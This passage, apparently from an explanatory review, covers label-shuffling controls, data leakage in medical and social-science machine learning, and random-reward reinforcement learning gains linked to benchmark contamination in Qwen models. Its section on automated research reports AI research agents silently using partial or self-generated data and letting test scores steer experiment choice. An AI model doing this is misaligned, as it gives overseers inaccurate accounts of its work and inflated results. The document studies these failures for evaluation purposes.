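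Cavallo and colleagues also tried choosing the model's settings on a random split of movements and then testing it on new children. Accuracy was only 58%, not significantly above chance. Settings that are good for recognizing individuals were evidently worse for recognizing the group.

Individuals are easy to recognize in many kinds of medical data. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) compared EEG sessions spread over 199 days and found that differences between people accounted for much more of the variation than changes between sessions. A model can reach high test accuracy on randomly labelled brain scans by recognizing the person, when slices of one person's scan are in both the training and test sets.

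With paired data, as in the mental rotation study, the independent unit is the person, so the control should shuffle the scores among people and then rebuild the pairs. Shuffling the pair labels directly would create contradictions, such as A scoring higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. No real set of scores contains these, so the shuffled task would differ in kind from the real one.

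### Retraining or fixed predictions

A hundred shuffles mean training a hundred extra models. Training once on the real labels, keeping the test predictions, and reshuffling only the test labels takes much less compute. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) explains that this method tests whether one particular classifier does better than chance, while retraining tests whether *any* such classifier can be learned from the data. The control should therefore repeat the whole procedure for each shuffle.

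Shuffling the test labels without retraining is valid for a finished model and a test set that is truly held out, where it serves much the same purpose as a standard error. But it can't find flaws in the training procedure, because no part of that procedure runs again. For example, the skin cancer model that recognizes individual patients makes predictions that match the real diagnoses but will match only about half of the shuffled ones, even if the developer shuffles by patient. Because the model isn't retrained on the shuffled diagnoses, the control can't reveal that it could learn those too.

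Fixed predictions can also give too many false alarms. Korkmaz simulated datasets with no signal and no leakage and evaluated models on them by *cross-validation*, which divides the data into parts and tests on each part after training on the others. With fixed predictions, a test at the 5% level gave a false alarm 7.8% of the time overall, and the rate rose from 6.0% with ten input features to 10.5% with 100. Korkmaz attributes this to the model picking up weak correlations in the noise during training. Cross-validation may contribute, since each example's label is also used to train the models that predict the others.

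With fixed predictions, the test was significant for 84% of the simulated datasets that had a real signal and no leakage, so a significant result didn't indicate leakage either. A test with retraining would often be significant on those datasets too, but the shuffled scores would give a second clue, because they rise above chance when the procedure leaks. Korkmaz used fixed predictions only to save time, estimating that retraining would have taken over 100 hours instead of 75 minutes, and made retraining the default in the software.

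Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found similar problems while testing whether probes can detect that a language model has seen a benchmark. A method that resampled the test items but kept the fitted probe fixed gave false alarms in up to 9% of simulations, compared with 2% for shuffling with a refitted probe. Refitting the probe wasn't enough, because Braun's score also included an estimated correction for differences in wording between the two sets of items, and the shuffles held that estimate fixed. Allowing for the uncertainty in the correction raised one result's $p$-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

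When training takes too much compute to repeat 100 times, a few full reruns are usually more useful than thousands of reshuffles against fixed predictions. Nineteen shuffles are enough to reach $p = 0.05$. If even one shuffled run scores far above chance, something is wrong with the procedure, and no p-value is needed. A single run at chance is weaker evidence, but it makes it unlikely that there is a large leak of the kind the shuffle can detect.

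### Labels that matter for the wrong reason

A model can pass every version of this control without having learned the intended concept. Zare trained a probe to tell whether an EEG recording came from a public dataset of 88 people or a collection of 1,187 recordings from a hospital in South Korea. The probe's AUC was 1.000 for all five pretrained networks in the study. Its average AUC over 20 label shuffles fell to between 0.488 and 0.506, so the probe could not have reached a perfect score on arbitrary labels.

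Further tests ruled out some simple explanations. The AUC was still 1.000 when Zare used 88 recordings from each collection, so the unequal sizes were not responsible. For REVE, it stayed above 0.999 after Zare rescaled each clip to remove differences in overall strength and filtered out frequencies outside 0.5 to 40 Hz, which removes interference from mains electricity. It is unknown what the probe used, because the collections differed in equipment, processing, population and mix of diagnoses, and the data can't separate their effects.

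Suppose someone pooled the two collections to train a dementia detector, and most of the dementia cases came from the Korean hospital. A probe that identified the hospital would score well on new patients from both places and fall to chance when the labels were shuffled. Passing the control therefore shows that the labels matter to the result, but not that they matter because of the disease.

Shuffling can expose a confound like this only if someone has recorded it. Suppose two clinics have equal numbers of patients, and 90% of the patients at clinic A have cancer, compared with 10% at clinic B. A model that recognizes only the clinic's camera scores 90%. Shuffling labels by patient across both clinics lowers the score to about 50%, so the model passes the control. Shuffling within each clinic preserves the 90% and 10% rates, and the model still scores 90% on every shuffle, which shows that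 its real score reflects nothing beyond the clinic. If all the cancer patients came from clinic A and all the others from clinic B, shuffling within clinics would leave every label unchanged and couldn't expose the confound.

Other explanations need other controls, and Zare used three alongside label shuffling. The simplest was a stronger baseline, a classifier using standard hand-designed measurements of the EEG signal. On the Korean recordings, where the task was to tell apart normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia, this classifier had an AUC of 0.734, compared with 0.677 for the best of the five pretrained networks.

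Another control replaced a network's pretrained weights with random ones to test whether pretraining had contributed anything. BIOT had passed the shuffled-label control on Alzheimer's disease with an AUC of 0.836, higher than under any shuffle. With random weights, its AUC was 0.835. The probe had detected a real link between the recordings and the diagnoses, but there was no sign that BIOT's pretraining had helped. On seizures, by contrast, REVE's AUC was 0.793 with pretrained weights and 0.691 with random ones.

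In the remaining control, Zare shuffled the diagnoses at an earlier stage of training. Zare adapted REVE using Western recordings, with either correct or scrambled diagnoses, and then tested it on the Korean recordings. On a two-class version of the task, the average score was 0.8397 with correct diagnoses and 0.8392 with scrambled ones. The training schedules also differed, which confounds the comparison, but it gives no reason to think the correct diagnoses helped.

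## Checking for leakage between training and test data

A shuffled-label control misses some kinds of leakage, such as the noisy copy of the outcome that Korkmaz added to a model's inputs. Finding errors like this requires tracing how the data was collected, prepared and split.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) trace leakage to how researchers collect, sample or prepare data. These steps can create a relationship between the inputs and the outcome that doesn't hold in the population the researchers want to make claims about.

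### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types, which they sort into three groups:

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data are not separate | No test set | Researchers report a model's accuracy on the same people they fitted it to |
| | Preparing all the data together | A developer copies rare cases to balance the classes, then splits the data, so copies of one case land in both sets |
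| | Choosing input features on all the data | A developer keeps the genes that best predict the outcome across all patients, including the test patients |
| | Duplicates | The same chemical appears in the training and test data under two names |
| The model uses an illegitimate input | Stand-in for the outcome | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
| The test data do not match the claim | Wrong time order | A developer trains a spam filter on June's mail and tests it on May's |
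| | Shared units | A model predicts gene mutations from tissue images, and images of the same patients appear in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | Researchers test an autism classifier without the borderline cases, which are often the hardest |

The blood-pressure, tissue and autism examples come from published studies. Whether an input is legitimate depends on the task. A record of blood-pressure drugs reveals the answer if the task is to detect high blood pressure, but it may be a legitimate input for predicting strokes.

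Earlier work didn't count sampling bias as leakage, and the term fits awkwardly because leaving out borderline cases doesn't pass any information to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also produces spurious correlations and inflated scores. For someone judging a test score, whether anyone has checked for sampling bias matters more than whether it is called leakage.

### How common leakage is

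Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews, from 17 fields, in which researchers documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. Every review reported leakage, which affected 294 papers in total.

The preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives a higher count, 329 papers from 20 reviews. The count seems to have fallen because the figures for two of those reviews were corrected. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer-security review, while the pair's current list counts 16 and 22. These corrections remove 54 papers, so the newly added reviews would account for 19 papers in the lower count. The current list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* website, had grown to 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields by May 2024. Almost a quarter of those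 papers (156) come from one review of legal research.

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported errors, which helps explain why they found leakage in all 17 fields. Their totals therefore don't show what share of all machine-learning papers have leakage. Among individual reviews, the share ranges from 18 of 122 papers in one neuroimaging review to 17 of 17 in a review of satellite imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

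### Civil-war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil wars to find out whether leakage changes scientific conclusions. Several papers had claimed that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), do far better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a search and kept the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared all their code and data.

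They found errors in four of the 12, the only four that claimed complex models were better. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) had incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) had used inputs that stood in for the outcome, which gave nearly perfect accuracy.

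Filling in missing values can cause leakage. If a program estimates them from all the other columns, including the outcome, the filled-in values contain information about the outcome, which a flexible model can learn to use.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had affected logistic regression too, but the complex models fitted the spurious patterns more easily. So comparing two models on the same leaky data is also unreliable, because the leak can help one more than the other.

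According to the preprint, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. A separate weakness was that nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. Blair and Sambanis (2020) reported an AUC of 0.85, but their test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that AUC.

### Auditing a project

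Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a *model info sheet*, a set of 21 questions about possible leakage. The answers should show that the training and test data are separate at every step, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data represent the population the claim is about. In their test, the sheet would have exposed the errors in all four civil-war papers. But a wrong answer can falsely reassure readers, and nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

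With access to those, an auditor can test for most types of leakage directly:

1. Search for test examples that are identical or nearly identical to training examples. Remove them and score the model again.
2. List the independent units, such as patients or documents, in each set, and confirm that none appears in both.
3. Find every preparation step that calculates something from the data, such as an average used to fill in missing values, and confirm that it uses only the training data. Do the same for feature selection.
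4. Ask of each input when it becomes known and whether anyone used the label to produce it.
5. Confirm that the training data come before the test data, and that each input uses only information available at the time of the prediction.
6. Tabulate the labels by clinic, machine and recording session. If the proportions differ, test how well a model can predict the labels from the batch alone.

Exact duplicates are easy to find, but near-duplicates require a decision about how similar is too similar. In the gene-expression data on three-year survival, Korkmaz looked for pairs of samples with a similarity score above 0.995. A random split put 33,885 such pairs on opposite sides. Holding out whole studies still left 21,435, possibly because some patients appear in several studies. These counts depend heavily on the threshold, which is why the audit should also measure how much the score changes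 without the duplicates. (With language models the problem is harder, because the training data may contain published test questions, including those from popular mathematics benchmarks.)

Choosing features before the split can produce an excellent score from pure noise. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 gene measurements for each of 50 patients, half of them ill, and the measurements have nothing to do with the illness. A developer keeps the ten measurements that correlate best with the diagnosis across all 50 patients. By chance, the average correlation of these ten will be about $r = 0.48$. The distance between the two groups' means on one such measurement, in standard deviations, is

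$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} \approx 1.09.$$

Adding up ten independent measurements, each with the appropriate sign, increases the distance between the groups by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to about 3.46. A classifier with its threshold halfway between the groups is then right with probability $\Phi(3.46/2)$, or about 96%. If the developer fits this classifier on 40 of the patients and tests it on the other ten, it will still score about 96% on average, but it will score 50% on new patients. The test score is too high because the developer used the test patients' diagnoses to select the measurements.

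An input can contain information from the future even when the split is correct. For example, a spam filter might use the number of complaints about a sender as an input. If the developer counts complaints in the complete archive, the count for a message from March will include complaints made in June. The developer has to count only the complaints made before each message arrived.

Batch effects are often less dramatic. Korkmaz trained the same kind of model on the survival data with no deliberately leaky inputs, using two splits. The AUC was 0.717 when samples from the same study could appear in both training and test data, and 0.682 when each study was held out in turn. Korkmaz attributes the difference to expression patterns specific to each study.

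Product developers can also try the model on a small scale in real use, where information that leaked into the dataset is no longer available. Kapoor and Narayanan note that this is common advice in engineering but doesn't suit research meant to support a scientific claim.

### Brain scans with random labels

In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured how much a test score can rise when the same people are in the training and test data. They used MRI scans of 200 people, half with Alzheimer's disease. Their networks classified flat images, so the researchers cut each three-dimensional scan into slices and kept the eight with the most information.

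They split the data either by patient or by slice. For the split by slice, they pooled all 1,600 slices and assigned them at random to training or test data. They found nine earlier studies that had clearly split their data by slice and reported accuracies between 90% and 99.9%.

Yagis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with random labels. They gave each person a made-up diagnosis, which applied to all eight of that person's slices. The table shows test accuracy for VGG16-v1, a pretrained image classifier whose final layers they retrained:

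| Labels | Split by patient | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| True | 66.0% | 94.2% |
| Random | 53.4% | 95.9% |

The network scored 95.9% on test slices even though their diagnoses were random. It had fitted 100% of its training slices, and with random labels it could do that only by memorizing which diagnosis went with which brain. For each test slice, the training data contained on average more than five of the same person's seven other slices. Slices of one brain look alike, so the network could recognize the brain in a new slice and repeat the random diagnosis it had memorized.

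With the split by slice, true labels gave a slightly lower score than random ones, so a score of 94.2% was no evidence that the network had learned anything about Alzheimer's. With the split by patient, true labels scored higher than random ones. The standard error of a score near 50% is about 3.5 points for 200 independent people, so the random-label score of 53.4% is consistent with chance and the true-label score of 66.0% is well above it.

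The leak may also have influenced the choice of settings. Yagis and colleagues chose the learning rate using validation data, which they split in the same way as the test data. In the split by slice, slices of one brain could be in both the training and validation data, so the settings that led to the most memorization would also have had the best validation scores. Memorization brought no such advantage in the split by patient. This may be why, on random labels, the network fitted 100% of its training slices in the split by slice but only 63.4% in the split by patient.

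The other two networks gave similar results on random labels, with accuracies of 94.8% and 93.7% in the split by slice and 49.3% and 50.8% in the split by patient. The researchers also tried smaller datasets of 34 people with true labels. VGG16-v1's accuracy fell to 54.4% in the split by patient, as one would expect with less data, but rose to 99.2% in the split by slice. An increase in accuracy after most of the data are removed is a good reason to suspect leakage.

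In a test on Parkinson's disease with another 200 people, none of the three networks did better than chance on new patients, yet all scored at least 94% when the data were split by slice. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted heavily and that better training might have narrowed the gap by raising the scores on new patients.

Readers can't always establish that a published result has this flaw. In *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease*, Nicholas, To and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate a study that reported nearly 100% accuracy at distinguishing stages of cognitive decline. Over seven comparisons, their median accuracy was 46% when they split the data by person and 84% when they split it by slice. Each comparison had only 16 test subjects, so 46% is consistent with chance.

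The pattern points to leakage, but the original paper reports splitting the data by subject. Nicholas and colleagues couldn't explain the discrepancy because they couldn't get the original code and used a later edition of the dataset.

### EEG recordings made in blocks

In some experiments, the time of a recording can reveal its label, much as a patient's identity did in the brain scans. Spampinato and colleagues reported that a network could use EEG to identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with 82.9% accuracy (chance is 2.5%). They had shown each person all 50 images of one kind in a single 25-second block, and the training and test images came from the same blocks.

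Li, Johansen and colleagues argued in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, first released as *Training on the test set?* (2018), that the network had learned when each recording was made, not which object the person was viewing. EEG signals drift slowly, so recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is looking at. When they took the training and test data from separate blocks, accuracy fell to chance. They also obtained nearly perfect accuracy with labels that varied by block but, like the random diagnoses in the MRI study, were unrelated to the images.

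In a follow-up from the same group, *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) summarized the criticism by writing that the EEG signal "encodes a clock". They reported that using separate recording sessions for training and testing doesn't solve the problem if both sessions show the objects in the same order.

Spampinato's group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo et al., 2020). They conceded that the original score was too high because they had used unfiltered data by mistake, and it contained the slow drift. After filtering, the original network's best accuracy was about 22%, and their newer network reached about 49%. They argued that drift could explain little of this accuracy, since the best results came from fast brain activity, between 55 and 95 cycles per second.

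They supported the argument with two tests. In the first, they took recordings from the ten-second blank screens between blocks and checked how often networks assigned them to the block before or after. Networks that relied on time should have done this often, but the rate was between 3.8% and 9.1%, compared with 5% by chance. In the second, they repeated the critics' experiment with mixed images and labels that depended only on the block. Accuracy was at most 11.4%, which they described as an inflation of less than 10%, whereas the critics had found about 50%. They attributed the critics' result to sessions of over 23 minutes with no reported breaks, which they said made subjects inattentive and caused strong drift.

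However, the figure of less than 10% depends on the analysis. Palazzo and colleagues got 19.6% accuracy on the block labels when they used the critics' filter and network and analysed each person separately. Their own newer network reached 15.8% with the same filter and everyone's data pooled. The blank-screen test isn't decisive either, because brain activity may differ between a blank screen and a picture in ways that stop a network from applying what it learned about time.

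A more basic problem is that each person saw each kind of object in only one block, so any signal specific to a block is also specific to a kind of object. No way of splitting one person's recordings can separate the two. Showing the images in random order avoids this problem. When Palazzo and colleagues did this, accuracy with the correct labels was at chance. They attributed this result to the rapid mixed presentation suppressing the brain's responses.

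Ahmed and colleagues showed one subject each image for longer, two seconds with a one-second gap. They recorded 40,000 presentations over ten sessions and confirmed in every run that the brain responded when images appeared. Their best two classifiers reached about 5% accuracy, twice chance, and the other three, including the type of network used in the original study, stayed at chance. EEG therefore seems to contain some information about the object, but nobody in this dispute has shown that a classifier can get close to 49% accuracy from it without also using information about the block.

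### Simulated leakage with no real signal

In real data, it is hard to tell how much of a score comes from leakage. Korkmaz simulated datasets in which the outcome had no relationship to the ordinary inputs, so that any score above chance had to come from a leak. Each leak took the form of one extra input. For comparison, Korkmaz also simulated datasets with a real signal, on which models without a leak had an average AUC of 0.75:

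| Extra input | AUC with no real signal | Average rise in AUC with a real signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.50 | – |
| Average outcome for the same person | about 0.72 | 0.089 |
| Average outcome for the same batch | about 0.73 | 0.093 |
| Noisy copy of the outcome | 0.99 | 0.244 |
| Future value of a biomarker | about 0.50 | 0.028 |

All these tests kept each person's data in either the training set or the test set. That didn't prevent the first leak, because Korkmaz had calculated each person's average outcome before the split, and those averages included the test labels. Splitting by person therefore doesn't replace checking where each input came from.

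Using future values of the biomarker did not inflate the score. The simulation was designed to link the biomarker to the outcome only through the real signal, so without that signal its future values were as useless as its present ones. An auditor who looked only at the score would have missed the error, which could inflate the score on another dataset where the biomarker does predict the outcome.

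The size of the inflation from a noisy copy follows from the amount of noise. Suppose the copy is 1 for positive cases and 0 for negative ones, plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between a random positive and a random negative case has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so the copy on its own has an AUC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

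For the simulations, where $\sigma$ was 0.3, the formula gives 0.99. For the survival data, Korkmaz used a much noisier copy with $\sigma = 1$, and the formula gives 0.76, close to the measured 0.77.

Korkmaz's software scans for leaky inputs by checking how well each one alone predicts the outcome, and flags those with an AUC of at least 0.95. By the formula above, it should catch a noisy copy of the outcome only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.43. It caught the copy in all 50 simulated datasets used to test it, but missed the one in the survival data. It also never flagged the averages by person or by batch.

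A second scan, which tests the inputs together, detected 74% of the simulated leaks and gave false alarms on 6% of clean datasets. The detection rate is about what we would expect if the scan caught nearly all the informative leaks and almost none of the future biomarkers. But on data with a real signal, it gave a significant result every time, with or without a leak. Automatic scans can point to suspicious inputs, but someone who understands the data has to decide whether they are legitimate.

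### Leakage in automated research

AI systems that carry out whole research projects can run many experiments without anyone watching. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the underlying language models couldn't have seen the answers in training. They then flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems, so a score clearly above 80% or 70%, respectively, would suggest leakage.

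Neither system trained on the test data. Even so, four of The AI Scientist v2's 20 runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. The system had sometimes used only part of the data it was given or generated its own dataset, and the finished papers didn't always disclose this. The noise ceiling helped detect that something was wrong, but Luo and colleagues had to read the code and logs to find out what.

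The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both let test scores influence which experiments they pursued. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on training and validation results, and then reversed the test scores so that the worst candidate had the best one. The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none when the test scores agreed with the other results. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing experiments this way makes test scores a less reliable measure of performance on new data, just as repeated use of a test set by human developers does.

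Luo and colleagues also measured how well a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect leakage in 200 finished projects, half of which had it. The model was right 45.5% of the time when given only the paper, no better than guessing, and 80.0% of the time when also given the logs and code. A newer model would probably be better at reading the code, but if a paper doesn't describe a faulty split, no auditor can find it from the paper alone.

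The test was somewhat artificial because the systems hadn't produced this kind of leakage themselves. The researchers added it by editing the code so that the training set included the test set, and they changed the logs to match. Subtler leaks might be harder to find.

Even with full access, the auditor caught 83% of the leaky projects but wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones. If one project in ten had leakage, an audit of 1,000 projects at these rates would correctly flag 83 and wrongly flag 198. Fewer than a third of the warnings would be right, so a person would still need to check the code of each flagged project before rejecting its results.

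## Scores that rise under random rewards

A model trained on meaningless labels should do no better than chance on held-out data. But when some language models were trained on mathematics with random rewards, which is an equivalent control, their test scores rose by more than 20 points. Researchers still disagree about why, and one of the main proposed explanations is that the models had memorized test questions.

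### Coin flips in place of a checker

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each question, and the program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Most of this research uses an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each response with the others to the same question. If the group's rewards have average $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, a response with reward $r_i$ gets the *advantage*

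$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four responses is correct, it has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other three has −0.58.

A random reward replaces the checker with a coin flip. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove that such a reward carries no information about correctness:

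$$I(R_t; C_t \mid H_t, X_t) = 0,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward, $C_t$ is whether the response is correct, $X_t$ is the question and $H_t$ is everything that happened earlier in training. The result holds for the whole run only if nobody uses the correct answers to choose between runs or decide when to stop.

A random reward is comparable to a random label, but the curves look different. A network can memorize fixed random labels, so its training loss falls while its held-out score stays at chance. A coin-flip reward is drawn anew for every response, so the average training reward stays near its starting value however long training lasts. The held-out score should not change either, and for a pretrained model it usually starts well above chance.

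Even if most of the rewarded responses are correct, that alone doesn't explain how random rewards could help, because most of the unrewarded responses are then correct too, and training makes those less likely.

### Large gains on Qwen models

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several kinds of reward. Before RLVR, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. After 300 training steps, the gains were:

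| Responses that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, at random | 21.4 |
| Those that put an answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The standard error of a score on 500 questions is about 2 points, so a lucky set of test questions can't explain a gain of 21 points. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses at random, instead of half, also raised the score by 15 to 20 points.

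Random and incorrect rewards generally left scores flat or lowered them in other model families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods that need few or no correct answers. Both worked well on Qwen models but often did not improve the others.

The gains were smaller on newer questions. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 edition, whose questions are more recent than the model's training data, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each edition has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

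### Existing habits of reasoning

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to ways of reasoning the model already had. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

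If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points, which is only half the gain from random rewards. Making the model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its score to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so it doesn't help a model that reasons badly in code.

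Code use can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers rewarded only responses without Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Unlike with the other rewards, code use under correct rewards rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words. This suggests that the model learned something from correct rewards that it didn't learn from the others.

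### Why coin flips might favour habits

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO that limits how far an update can move the probability of a token (a word or part of a word). With the usual limit of 20%, a reward stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%, or down once it has fallen by 20%. Random pushes cancel out on average within these limits, but beyond them only the pushes back toward the old probability remain.

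*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this favours likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can receive the upward correction but never the downward one. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can receive both.

Experiments on clipping have given conflicting results. Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three different ways and got no reliable gain, although some individual runs improved by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the training several times and found that the model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than that of the unclipped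 rewards. However, the unclipped contribution averages out to roughly zero when rewards are random, so a much smaller but consistent push from clipping could still matter over hundreds of steps.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, the expected loss of useful advantage is

$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

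With 16 responses, this loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when either two or 14 are. Chen and colleagues add that in stronger models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong responses. But a smaller loss doesn't explain where an improvement comes from.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are more informative. A Llama model that had been fine-tuned on the output of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training broke down. It also improved with clipping on, so the effect is not unique to Qwen. Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination can't be responsible, because the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may be contaminated too and didn't gain as much. That shows only that contamination isn't enough by itself. They themselves report signs of MATH-500 contamination in the models from which the improved Llama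 was derived.

### Finishing the question from memory

Contamination, a form of leakage, would be a simple explanation. If the model saw the test questions and answers during pretraining, RLVR would only have to make it recall the answers more often.

Wu and colleagues tested for this with *partial-prompt completion*. They gave a model the first 60% of each question and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word:

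| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, Qwen scored only 2.0%. Since the truncated questions usually lack information needed to solve them, this is very strong evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500.

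Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in common benchmark questions, which it couldn't do by repeating stored answers. Recall may therefore not have caused the gains, though the model might still have memorized how to solve each type of question.

### Problems the model cannot have seen

To remove contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, first with five steps of calculation per problem and then with ten. The model rarely got long decimal answers exactly right, so they gave partial credit. For an answer $a$ and a correct value $b$, the reward was

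$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Only the correct reward gave steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at best marginal gains on the five-step problems, and these gains faded on the ten-step ones. Performance collapsed when the researchers inverted the reward. They conclude that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500.

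The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen at everything, but it doesn't show that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. The long random calculations are new, but they also differ from MATH-500 problems in style and difficulty. If random rewards only strengthen habits that happen to suit MATH-500, they should fail on these calculations even without contamination. A better comparison would use new problems similar to MATH-500 in style and difficulty.

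Part of the MATH-500 gain also came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model did much better without the chat template, the standard formatting around a question. Much of its apparent improvement during RLVR only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the Shao study, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if RLVR is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

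### Looking for memorized answers inside the network

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B as it trained on incorrect rewards. The model became better at predicting the answers to MATH-500 questions but worse at predicting the full text of questions and answers. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. A model learning to recall particular answers might well show Qwen's pattern.

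They then restored some of the original weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. On questions they had classified as leaked, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath. Accuracy stayed at 70% on a sample of LiveMathBench questions. They infer that these layers trigger recall of memorized answers.

However, they classified a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. Questions the model got right only because it wrote more code or formatted answers better would also be classified as leaked. Because the group contains only questions the model got right after RLVR, its score on them will also tend to fall after almost any disturbance to the model. Qwen could complete hardly any MinervaMath questions from partial prompts, so either the partial-prompt test missed the contamination or something other than recall raised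 the MinervaMath score.

In a more selective experiment, Yan and colleagues trained a probe to flag prompts that seemed to trigger recall, then damped 50 neurons in layer 19 on those prompts only. The model lost 19 of the 128 MATH-500 answers it had gained, about 15%. The probe flagged none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. This suggests that recall contributed to some of the gains, but the model kept most of the gained answers.

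Yan and colleagues also saw small gains on LiveMathBench, where they found no sign of memorization. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute the gains to better answer format and to abilities the model already had, which is close to Shao and colleagues' explanation.

### Random rewards as a measuring tool

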